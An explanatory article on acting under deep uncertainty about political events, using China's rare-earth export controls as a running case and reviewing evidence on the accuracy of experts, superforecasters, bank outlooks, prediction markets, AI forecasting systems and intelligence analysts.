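# Acting on Weak Political Forecasts: Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty

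## What is deep uncertainty, and why are political events prone to it?

Governments and investors often have to act on a political event, such as a war, an election or a new round of sanctions, before they know whether it will happen. Political forecasts are a weak basis for these decisions. Decision-making under deep uncertainty is the study of how to choose well in such situations.

The supply of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, electric motors and weapons, is a recent case. China put export controls on some of them in April 2025 and widened the controls sharply that October. After a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, it paused the October measures for a year. When the year ended, the Ministry of Commerce extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, without giving other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls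 until January* (2026).

In November 2026, a European ministry of industry deciding whether to stockpile critical metals does not know whether China will cut supply. A stockpile would tie up public money and look foolish if trade carried on. Without one, factories could run short early in the new year. The French government has decided to build reserves of rare earths and other critical metals. 24matins' *Minerais critiques, aides publiques, stocks* (2026) reports that the Caisse des dépôts, a state-owned financial institution, will run them and that some public aid to industry will depend on firms diversifying their suppliers. The reserves are due in 2027, so China's January deadline may well pass before they exist.

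### Risk and uncertainty

Most discussions start from a distinction that the American economist Frank Knight made in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for situations in which people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations in which they do not, usually because the case is too close to unique to belong to such a group.

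Knight illustrated the difference with three examples. Anyone can work out, without throwing a fair die, that it has a one-in-six chance of showing a six. An insurer can't work out from first principles the chance that a particular house will burn down this year, but it can count the fires in its records of thousands of houses, spread the losses over all its customers and treat them as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging his works can also make an estimate, but he has no set of similar decisions to check it against. Knight thought that most of what people do in life resembles the manufacturer's decision more than the insurer's.

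He did not think the line was sharp. He wrote of "all gradations" between a perfectly uniform group and a wholly unique judgement, and doubted that either extreme ever occurs in practice. He also conceded, though his followers sometimes forget it, that someone who faces a single case and treats it on its own will put odds on it and act on them exactly as if they had been measured.

After that concession, Knight had to answer an objection he knew from the economist Irving Fisher, that if every probability is somebody's estimate, the manufacturer's is no different from any other. Bayesian statisticians, who will attach a probability to any statement, would broadly agree with Fisher today. Knight replied that people in the manufacturer's position estimate the chance of success and also judge how far to trust that estimate, and that what they do depends on both. A ministry analyst can write down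 a 15% chance of an embargo, but a colleague with the same information may write down 40%, and they can't settle which is right by consulting a table of past embargoes.

### Deep uncertainty and its levels

The modern definition of deep uncertainty includes this kind of disagreement. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the American research institute RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things. These are the models that describe what drives the future, the probabilities of the main variables, and the value of the possible outcomes. Many later definitions include only the models and the probabilities. Disagreements over values can be just as hard to resolve, but they are a different problem from not knowing what will happen.

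The words "cannot agree" make this definition broader than Knight's. Everyone involved may hold a firm probability, but the decision is still deeply uncertain if those probabilities conflict and nobody has the evidence to reconcile them. For example, a cabinet split over China's intentions faces deep uncertainty even if no minister feels any doubt.

Uncertainty ranges by degrees from a known probability to plain ignorance. In 2003 the policy analyst Warren Walker and colleagues proposed a scale for rating how much people know about the future state of the world, how the system works, the outcomes, and the weight that different parties will give to those outcomes. The rare-earth examples below are illustrations.

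| Level | What people can say | In the rare-earth case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roughly what will happen, because the past is a good guide | This week's shipment will arrive, give or take a day or two |
| 2 | What could happen, with a probability for each outcome | By long records, one container in fifty fails inspection at the port |
| 3 | A short list of plausible futures, without probabilities | China renews the pause, lets it lapse, or signs a lasting deal |
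| 4a | Many plausible futures, and rival accounts of how things work | Analysts dispute what moves Beijing, how fast new mines could open and what buyers would do |
| 4b | Only that a surprise is possible | Something that is on nobody's list |

Other scales add a step at which people can rank the futures by likelihood but cannot put numbers on them. Analysts who use the scale above tend to reserve "deep" for Level 4, but the definition in Lempert and colleagues, read literally, also covers Level 3, where nobody has probabilities either. The label matters less than the fact that one subject can sit at several levels at once. For example, next week's shipments of a metal are at Level 1, while its supply in 2032 is at Level 4.

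In *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel consider the kinds of uncertainty that probabilities cannot handle to be more important and the hardest to deal with. Standard planning methods deal with the kind that probabilities can handle.

### Predict-then-act

People usually plan by settling on a forecast and then choosing the best action for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) call this predict-then-act in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, and grant that it works well when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. A baker ordering flour for next week can reasonably plan this way.

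Suppose a magnet maker can spend €3 million on a six-month reserve of rare earths that would prevent a €40 million loss in an embargo. A manager who considers only the most likely outcome, no embargo, buys nothing. A more careful manager asks for the probability of an embargo. At 5%, the expected loss is €2 million and the reserve is not worth buying, but at 15% the expected loss is €6 million and it is. The decision therefore depends on a probability that nobody can check, because a one-year pause followed by a two-month extension is far too little evidence to tell 5% from 15%.

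Sometimes a political forecast is hidden in the assumptions behind an estimate. After the attacks of September 2001, American insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the federal government would compensate insurers for their losses in very large attacks. When renewal was debated in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the Act would cost taxpayers money. They assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to property owners who had no insurance. As Lempert and colleagues recount, analysts at RAND let that payment range from nothing to full compensation, varied sixteen other uncertain quantities, and found that the Act saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions. Almost any figure other than zero would have reversed the agencies' conclusion. RAND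 developed the method behind this analysis, robust decision-making, and has an interest in showing it at its best. Even so, the weak point in the official estimate was clearly its prediction of what Congress would do.

A plan that relies on one forecast can also go wrong before anyone acts on it. Opponents of a policy can attack the projection behind it, and the meeting is then spent debating whether the chance of an embargo is 5% or 15% instead of asking which stockpile would be tolerable in either case. If everyone accepts the forecast, the danger is overconfidence. Planners of the Channel Tunnel relied on traffic studies, most of which left out budget airlines and the price cuts ferry companies would make in response. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than the studies had predicted.

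Forecasting is still useful under deep uncertainty. Even a planner who refuses to give probabilities has to decide which futures are plausible enough to consider, which is itself a rough forecast. The objection is to plans that work only if the forecast is right.

### Why political events resist prediction

Climate and technology can also be deeply uncertain, but politics adds difficulties of its own, beginning with a shortage of comparable cases. A forecaster's natural first step is to look for the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in comparable cases. If governments had extended 12 of 15 earlier pauses in export controls, the base rate for an extension would be 80%. But the forecaster has to decide whether to count all pauses, only China's, or only those between rivals in the middle of a trade war. Knight saw that one can always form a class by defining similarity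 loosely. The looser the definition, the less relevant the class is to the case at hand, but a strict definition may leave only two or three events. Cases also become less relevant with time. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 came before the United States had a strategic petroleum reserve, so it is an imperfect guide to later embargoes.

Political events are also harder to forecast when few people decide them. Knight remarked that a producer can predict what a whole market will want more easily than one customer can predict his own wants, because individual whims cancel out in a crowd. A handful of officials in Beijing, perhaps one man, will decide on an embargo, and nothing averages out the effects of mood, health or advice. Elections are easier to forecast, since millions of people vote and pollsters can ask them beforehand. Close races are still hard, because a shift of one voter in a hundred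 can change the government.

Unlike the weather, political events can change in response to forecasts, because governments read forecasts about themselves. If an intelligence service warns of an invasion, the threatened country may mobilise and the attacker may reconsider, so the warning will look mistaken even though it was sound when given. A forecast can also help cause the event, as when talk of a shortage leads buyers to hoard and their hoarding produces the shortage. This is a particular problem for predict-then-act, which treats the chance of the event as fixed while the planner chooses, even though the choice may change it. For example, a large French stockpile would make an embargo less painful for France, and so less useful to China as a threat.

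The people who know most about a political decision often gain by hiding it. A government will issue the same warning whether it is bluffing or serious. In late November 2026 China extended, again for two months, its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese trade researcher who saw this as "continued goodwill and flexibility". An American buyer could just as reasonably conclude that the government likes to keep reminding buyers of the threat. Because Global Times is a state newspaper, readers have reason to discount its interpretation, but not to believe the opposite one.

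Ordinary people also hide their political views. Lempert, Popper and Bankes count the sudden and peaceful end of the Cold War among the well-publicised failures of prediction. Citizens of the Soviet bloc had good reason to keep quiet about what they thought of their rulers, so nobody, including the rulers, could easily tell how weak their support had become.

Some political uncertainty comes from luck. Stalin died of a stroke in March 1953, and many historians think his death hastened the Korean armistice that July. In January, even a perfectly informed analyst could not have predicted the stroke.

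### What a forecaster owes, and what the decision-maker must settle

Because political events are nearly unique, it is hard to check a forecast of one against similar cases. Knight suggested grouping one person's judgements about all sorts of events and asking how often that person is right. Modern scoring of forecasters rests on this idea.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 of them occur, so a single miss at 70% proves very little. For quantities, the forecaster can give an uncertainty interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, such as a 90% interval of 2 to 9 months for the length of an embargo. Over many such forecasts, about nine in ten of the 90% intervals should contain the true value. If only six in ten do, the forecaster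 is overconfident, meaning that the stated probabilities or ranges are more certain than the record justifies.

Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If half of a set of events happen, a person who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events will happen. The Brier score separates this person from a more informative forecaster. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, while a forecaster who says either 90% or 10% and leans the right way nine times in ten averages 0.09.

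All these measures judge what a forecaster says may happen and how likely it is. Someone else chooses how to act on the forecast. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) makes leaders responsible for deciding how much exposure to outside forces is right, given the stakes, the circumstances and the risk tolerance of the other people involved. Two firms can accept the same 15% forecast of an embargo and rightly respond differently. For example, a carmaker with only one magnet supplier might buy a reserve of magnets, while a software company might do nothing.

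Problems arise when the analyst or the minister does the other's job. If an analyst raises a 15% estimate to 40% because an embargo would be a disaster, the harm gets counted twice, since the minister will also weigh it when deciding what to do. If a minister insists on a yes or no answer, the analyst has to decide in private how much risk the country should run. The two jobs can't be fully separated, because the minister's plan can change the odds of an embargo, as with the French stockpile. So the minister has to tell the analyst which plans are being considered, and the analyst may need to estimate the probability of an embargo separately for each.

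## How far can forecasts of political events be trusted?

A minister who is told there is a 15% chance of an embargo will want to know how accurate similar forecasts have been. Researchers have scored political forecasts by academics, volunteers, banks, traders and AI systems. The scores depend on who made the forecast, but often more on its subject and how far ahead it was made.

### Experts and tournament forecasters

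The best-known study is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, published in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Starting in the 1980s, he asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on events one, three or five years ahead, inside and outside their own fields. He then compared their forecasts with what happened.

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* found that specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, or a simple base rate on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. In practice, someone who knew only how often leaders fall could do about as well as someone who had studied one leader for years. People often summarise the book as showing that experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock,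 Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) rejects that summary. The book did not show that experts forecast no better than chance. It also did not show that forecasts beyond five years are futile, because it had no data on them.

Tetlock also found that habits of thought predicted accuracy better than credentials did. Experts who drew on many ideas made more accurate forecasts than those who fitted every event to one big theory.

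In his next large study, Tetlock looked for people who were good at forecasting. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency that serves the American intelligence services, ran a tournament on questions about world politics, most of which closed within a year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and called the top 2% each year "superforecasters". Tetlock and colleagues estimated that a short training course improved accuracy by 8–12%, and that picking superforecasters improved it by 25–40%.

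The volunteers were also well calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2016) found in three years of tournament data that forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy, with an average overconfidence of about three percentage points. Most of the overconfidence was in the most confident forecasts, so a user should be more wary of a 95% forecast than of a 65% one. These forecasters practised on scored questions and saw their results. Others do worse, and a study of some 2,000 national security officials found heavy overconfidence.

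Superforecasters have no special knowledge of most of the subjects they forecast, but this seems to reduce their accuracy only slightly over a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters with specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. In 2022 the institute, a research group to which Tetlock belongs, brought 169 people together to forecast these risks. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

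### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Tetlock also asked small groups of forecasters some much longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he could score their answers. In both years he asked how likely each of about twenty countries was to test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he added 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change, either through secession or through war or negotiation with a neighbour.

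He chose borders and nuclear status to give forecasters a fair chance, because both change slowly but often enough for a forecaster to be wrong. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change.

The table gives the Brier scores, in which lower is better. When events are this rare, the usual benchmark of 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, is far too easy to beat. Someone who knew nothing and said "no change" every time would have averaged 0.08 on the nuclear questions. Tetlock and colleagues therefore also used a harder benchmark, an imaginary forecaster who gives every country the true base rate for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

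| Subject and horizon | True base rate for every country | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear questions, specialists had an average error of 0.034 across the three periods, compared with 0.057 for non-specialists. On border questions, specialists averaged 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For both groups, error grew about 2.5 times faster per year on border questions than on nuclear ones.

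The nuclear specialists knew a good deal, as the probabilities behind these scores show. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did in 2006. The border specialists gave an average of only 37% to the border changes that happened within 25 years and 14% to those that did not.

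The nuclear specialists put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50% in about 8% of their forecasts, compared with 5% for the non-specialists. But the specialists were wrong in only 23% of those cases, while the non-specialists were wrong in 45% of theirs.

These results come from very few forecasters and events. There were 13 forecasters in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, of whom 11 specialised in nuclear weapons and nine in borders. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on India, Pakistan and North Korea, but it remained when the researchers also counted Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya as hard cases. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and answered on a scale with ten-point steps, and 65% of their answers were zero.

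Luck also matters in a record this short. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others at 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. Ten years without an attack is too short a period to tell whether the true risk was nearer 5% or 13%.

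### Year-ahead outlooks from banks and consultancies

Investors and company boards more often read the outlooks that banks and political-risk firms publish each December or January, and rarely see scored probabilities from forecasting tournaments. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 of these outlooks from the past decade, by 15 institutions including Goldman Sachs, Citi, the consultancy Teneo and the International Monetary Fund. She used a public scoring guide, and a second researcher graded every outlook independently. Only 16% named the event that went on to move markets, and only three explained how it would affect a portfolio.

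The outlooks' numerical forecasts were not much help. Banks expected American shares to rise in 2022, but shares fell 19%. They were too pessimistic about 2023, when shares rose 24%. Most big banks also forecast a recession in 2023 that did not happen.

Mouynes, a former foreign minister of Panama, runs a geopolitical advisory firm, so she competes with some of the forecasters she graded. Her test is also severe, because a 10% forecast for an event that didn't happen would count as a miss, though it may have been sound. Someone also has to decide after the year is over which event moved markets, and the 16% has no benchmark, such as the share that a well-read person would have named by listing ten obvious risks.

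More damagingly, she found that most outlooks could not have been scored as forecasts, because they give no probabilities or dates and offer themes such as "AI is a risk" that no outcome could contradict. Mouynes is not quite right that nobody had kept score before. Stratfor reviews its own forecasts every year, as in *Grading Our 2025 Annual Forecast* (2026). The consultancy Eurasia Group has its list of top risks reviewed by its own media company, as in GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed*. The top risk for 2025 was that a lack of international leadership would get much worse, which the reviewers judged "an easy call", though it was also hard to get wrong.

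Judging forecasters only by their famous successes is misleading. Mouynes mentions Jiang Xueqin, a lecturer who became famous online for predicting the war between the United States and Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Jiang has made hundreds of other predictions, most of which are wrong or still open.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market produces a numerical forecast that updates all day. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents suggests a 70% chance. Traders lose money when they are wrong, which gives them a reason to be careful that the writer of a yearly outlook does not have.

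How accurate the prices are depends partly on how one measures accuracy. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* describes a study by Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University. They examined about 2,500 political markets, with $2.5 billion of trading, in the last five weeks of the 2024 American election campaign. Prices favored the correct outcome in 93% of markets on PredictIt, a small exchange, but only 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, the largest.

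A spokesman for Kalshi objected that the right test is calibration, on which he called the exchange "almost perfectly accurate". He has a point about the headline figures, because an exchange that lists many close races will get a lower share of calls right than one that lists safe seats, even if its prices are better.

Clinton replied that accuracy had not been the main finding. The same contract, such as the winner of the presidency, sold at different prices on different exchanges, and its daily price changes on those exchanges were largely unrelated. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a price rise on one day tended to reverse the next. If traders had been responding to news about the election, prices should have moved together. Clinton and Huang think that traders were mostly responding to one another. They also blame Polymarket's lack of a cap on bets, which let one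 French trader hold more than a fifth of the "yes" shares on a Trump victory. They also observe that contracts on a narrow Democratic win and on a narrow Republican win of the same size sometimes rose together, though only one could happen. This is weaker evidence, because both become more likely if a landslide comes to look less likely.

The evidence on calibration is more favourable. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, covers 188,509 Polymarket contracts that closed between late 2022 and the end of 2025. Overall, the Brier score for market prices was 40% lower than for a simple benchmark. The reduction was largest in politics, at 57%, and smallest in sport, at 26%.

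The thesis also found that prices in every subject, including politics, were consistently too close to 50%, so favourites were slightly too cheap and outsiders too expensive. Pooled over all subjects, the best fit multiplied the logarithm of the odds by 1.112, a modest correction that turns a price of 80 cents into a probability of about 82% and a price of 90 cents into about 92%. The bias was larger when the event was further away. One likely reason is that a trader who buys a favourite at 90 cents a year ahead ties up the money for a year to earn ten cents.

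These findings are compatible with Clinton's. Prices that fluctuate for no good reason can still be right on average over thousands of contracts, but a single price that a ministry checks on one afternoon includes that noise.

A recent upset shows how hard it is to judge a single market price. In August 2026, traders on both Kalshi and Polymarket gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, but David Crowley beat her by less than half a percentage point (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*). One of Kalshi's founders answered critics with "5% is not 0%". That is true, and candidates accurately priced at 95% should lose about one time in twenty, but the same defence would fit any result, so it doesn't show that this price was accurate.

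Two other favourites, each at about 75%, had lost that year. Spencer Pratt came third in the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June, and Representative Thomas Massie lost a Republican primary in Kentucky in May. Journalists picked these races because the favourites lost, so multiplying the three probabilities of defeat, which gives about 1 in 300, is not a fair measure of the forecasts. A fair test would count the defeats among all primary favourites who stood at 95%.

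The exchanges' reputation before Wisconsin had the same weakness. Their favourites won every state in the 2024 presidential election, but most states were never in doubt and the close ones tended to move together, so the record amounted to far fewer than fifty independent successes. In Wisconsin the polls had also pointed to an easy win for Hong. Because traders read polls, agreement between prices and polls is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts.

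### AI systems

Until 2025 the best AI systems were clearly worse at forecasting than the best people, but the gap has since closed. The most discussed evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test. Half of its questions come from data series, such as prices or counts of conflict events. The other half come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, and forecasters see the price or crowd estimate for each of these platform questions.

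In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no detectable difference in accuracy between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. The institute interpreted its results as parity, not a clear lead for AI.

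Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' work, disagreed. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters, who normally work in teams and revise often, worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The company also objects that too few questions resemble what governments ask. "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" counted as a question from a prediction platform, although a climate database will settle it. Finally, it argues that AI systems may be copying the prices they see. Forecasts by one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

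Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, tested the copying objection on ForecastBench's own data in *The Copier Line*. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the price they had been shown, and none beat it by a statistically significant margin after correction for running 527 tests. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9.

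A large part of the skill that human and AI forecasters show on these questions therefore comes from the traders who set the market price. A government asking about an event that no one is trading on would have to forecast without that price.

Dominus also found that scores from different months are not comparable. In the spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on these questions. By August, the superforecasters' score was 75.6 and Cassi's system's was 76.6. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, and most of the drop in their score came from a change in the scale.

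The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The forecasting platform Metaculus has been running a live contest that addresses some of Good Judgment's complaints. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the platform, answer the same questions as the AI systems in the same weeks. The professionals can discuss the questions for three days, and the AI systems cannot see the professionals' forecasts.

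The professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer, which chance could easily explain. The points come from the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities. If the professionals gave a 70% probability to an event that then happened, a gap of 20 points means the AI team gave it about 57%, and a gap of 0.26 points means 69.8%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system over the summer.

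Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that AI systems could not compete with the best people on political questions. He explains why he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He now thinks that people often use judgement in place of analysis they have no time to do, and that AI systems have the time. For a question on Ethiopia's election, for example, the company's system read the election board's results in Amharic.

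Nobody has run a contest like this over five years, because no current system is five years old. The AI results therefore apply to questions that close within a few months.

### Which questions, and how far ahead

Over a few weeks or months, good forecasters do well on political events that have a fixed date and plenty of public information, such as elections with regular polls or central bank decisions. Some of this success is easy, because many political questions ask whether something will change, and the answer is often "no". In the spring Metaculus contest, 67% of the yes-or-no questions ended in "no". A forecaster who always predicts no change will be right most of the time but will be no use to a ministry that fears a coup. The forecasters worth paying for raise the probability of a change before it happens.

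Predicting a year ahead that some political shock will happen is much easier than predicting which one. The outlooks Mouynes graded did badly at naming the shock. If a few dozen governments each have a small chance of a coup, a forecaster can estimate the total number of coups that year with some confidence and still have little idea where they will happen. An insurer or a fund with holdings in all of those countries can use the total, but a mining company with one site needs a forecast for the country it operates in.

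The Tetlock data support trusting some forecasts of slow changes over five to ten years. On borders, specialists and non-specialists both had about a third less error than if they had always forecast the true base rate, so they could tell the more dangerous borders from the safer ones. At 25 years, their error was only about an eighth lower. On nuclear weapons, specialists still had half the error of the base rate at 25 years.

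The difference probably lies in how much has to happen before the event. A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs years of work that other governments can watch. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions could give a forecaster most of what they need: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is under threat, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether pressure or aid could make it stop. A leader who wants a neighbour's territory may need only an existing army and a good opportunity. Specialists can describe the grievance for years without learning when the leader will order an attack.

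Forecasts of disasters that have never happened, or haven't happened for decades, are the hardest to check. By 1997 nobody had used a nuclear weapon in combat for 52 years. The nuclear specialists in Tetlock's group put the chance of one being used within 50 years at 29% and the non-specialists put it at 30%, but their agreement is not evidence that either estimate is right.

People also tend to get the arithmetic of long horizons wrong. If the chance of an event is the same every year and each year is independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T, where f is the yearly chance. A 1% yearly risk becomes 63% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues applied this rule to the five-year forecasts and found that most people who gave 10% or more for five years raised their numbers too little for longer periods. By this rule, a forecaster who gives 20% for five years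 should give 36% for ten and 67% for twenty-five.

China will decide in January 2027 whether to extend its pause on export controls. The decision is only weeks away, but a few officials will make it and there are hardly any precedents, so even a good forecaster may do little better than assume that the pattern of short extensions will continue. A magnet maker planning a factory needs to know whether supply will fail at any time in the next ten years. If the risk of an embargo is 5% a year, the chance of at least one in that period is about 40%. This assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which would probably stop being true after the first embargo.

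## How wide should a forecaster's stated uncertainty be?

National security officials are badly overconfident when they answer quickly. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were students on one of four advanced military courses, including those at the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. Each official gave the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

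Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 95% chance were true 62% of the time. The tournament volunteers' 95% forecasts came true about 85% of the time. When officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. They did no better with words than with numbers, since 32% of the statements they rated "almost certain" were false. All nineteen groups that took the survey between 2015 and 2023 were overconfident.

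Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% every time. About two-thirds of them did worse than 0.25, and 16% could have expected a better score from random numbers. They did know something, since the statements they thought likelier were more often true, but they claimed so much certainty that their scores lost the benefit of that knowledge. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

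### Why claiming less certainty helps

If a forecaster gives a probability f to each claim in a group, and a share p of the claims turn out to be true, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term does not depend on f, and it is 0.245 when p is 57%. The second term is the penalty for stating a probability that differs from p. A forecast of 90% adds a penalty of 0.109, for a total of 0.354. A forecast of 60% adds only 0.001, for a total of 0.246.

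That is barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would score by always saying 50%, so the correction removes false certainty without adding much knowledge. It can still change a decision. For the magnet maker in the earlier example, a 5% chance of an embargo was too low to justify a €3 million reserve. But if an analyst is 95% sure there will be no embargo, and such claims come true only 62% of the time, the chance of an embargo is 38%. The expected loss is then about €15 million, and the reserve is well worth buying.

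Friedman also tested a quick remedy by having 689 officials spend about two minutes before the survey reading that earlier groups had been overconfident and that almost everyone would have scored better with less certainty. They averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not read it. Greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement. The briefed group still scored worse than someone who always said 50%, and because each official took only one survey, nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

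In another experiment, half the officials judged a statement and the other half judged its opposite. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two groups' average probabilities should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%, and the total exceeded 100% in 244 pairs. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false.

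An analyst who hears only the question "Will China cut off supplies?" is therefore likely to give too high a probability. Friedman recommends considering several possibilities at once, so on rare earths the analyst could divide 100% between another extension of the pause, its lapse and a lasting deal. In 2002 American intelligence concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes were for conventional rockets, and Friedman thinks the analysts might have done better if they had weighed the two explanations side by side.

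The survey measured first impressions, since officials answered quickly and had far less reason to take care than in a real decision. Most questions were about present facts, and only 2,546 answers were forecasts. The officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts, but those questions may have been harder. Finished intelligence reports go through research and review, so the survey is a poor guide to how far to trust them.

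### Analysts who were too cautious

Friedman advises officials to treat an outcome they think likely as closer to 60% than 90%, and an unlikely one as closer to 40% than 10%. He would adjust other people's advice the same way. This goes too far as a general rule, because some forecasters are already too cautious.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts working on the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The average Brier score was 0.074, where lower is better, compared with 0.240 for giving every event the true base rate. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, but their probabilities were not extreme enough. Events they rated as likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they rated as unlikely happened less often.

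Mandel and Barnes corrected this with a formula that turns a stated probability f into fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ). Values of a above 1 push probabilities away from 50%, and values below 1 pull them towards it. The small correction that best fitted Polymarket's prices was of the same kind. The best value for the Canadian analysts was 2.2, which turns 60% into about 71% and 75% into about 92%. This reduced the typical gap between the stated probability and how often the events happened from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

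Friedman's advice would have made these forecasts worse. If an analyst's 75% forecasts come true 92% of the time, their expected Brier score is about 0.10, where lower is better. Raising the forecasts to 92% improves the score to 0.07, while lowering them to 60% worsens it to 0.18.

One likely reason for the contrast with Friedman's results is that the Canadian analysts made their forecasts more deliberately. They specialised in their regions and consulted colleagues, and a manager reviewed each forecast. Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts who must defend their work to sceptical readers become careful. In support of this, the analysts were most underconfident on the questions that were hardest and most important to policy.

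Easy questions would not explain why the analysts were more underconfident on the hard ones, though some of the forecasts sound easy, such as one that neither of two countries would launch an offensive war in the next six months. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), also found underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts expressed in words, and no sign that the analysts did well mainly because the topics were easy. The first study left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were too ambiguous to score. Counting them as partly right or wrong raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

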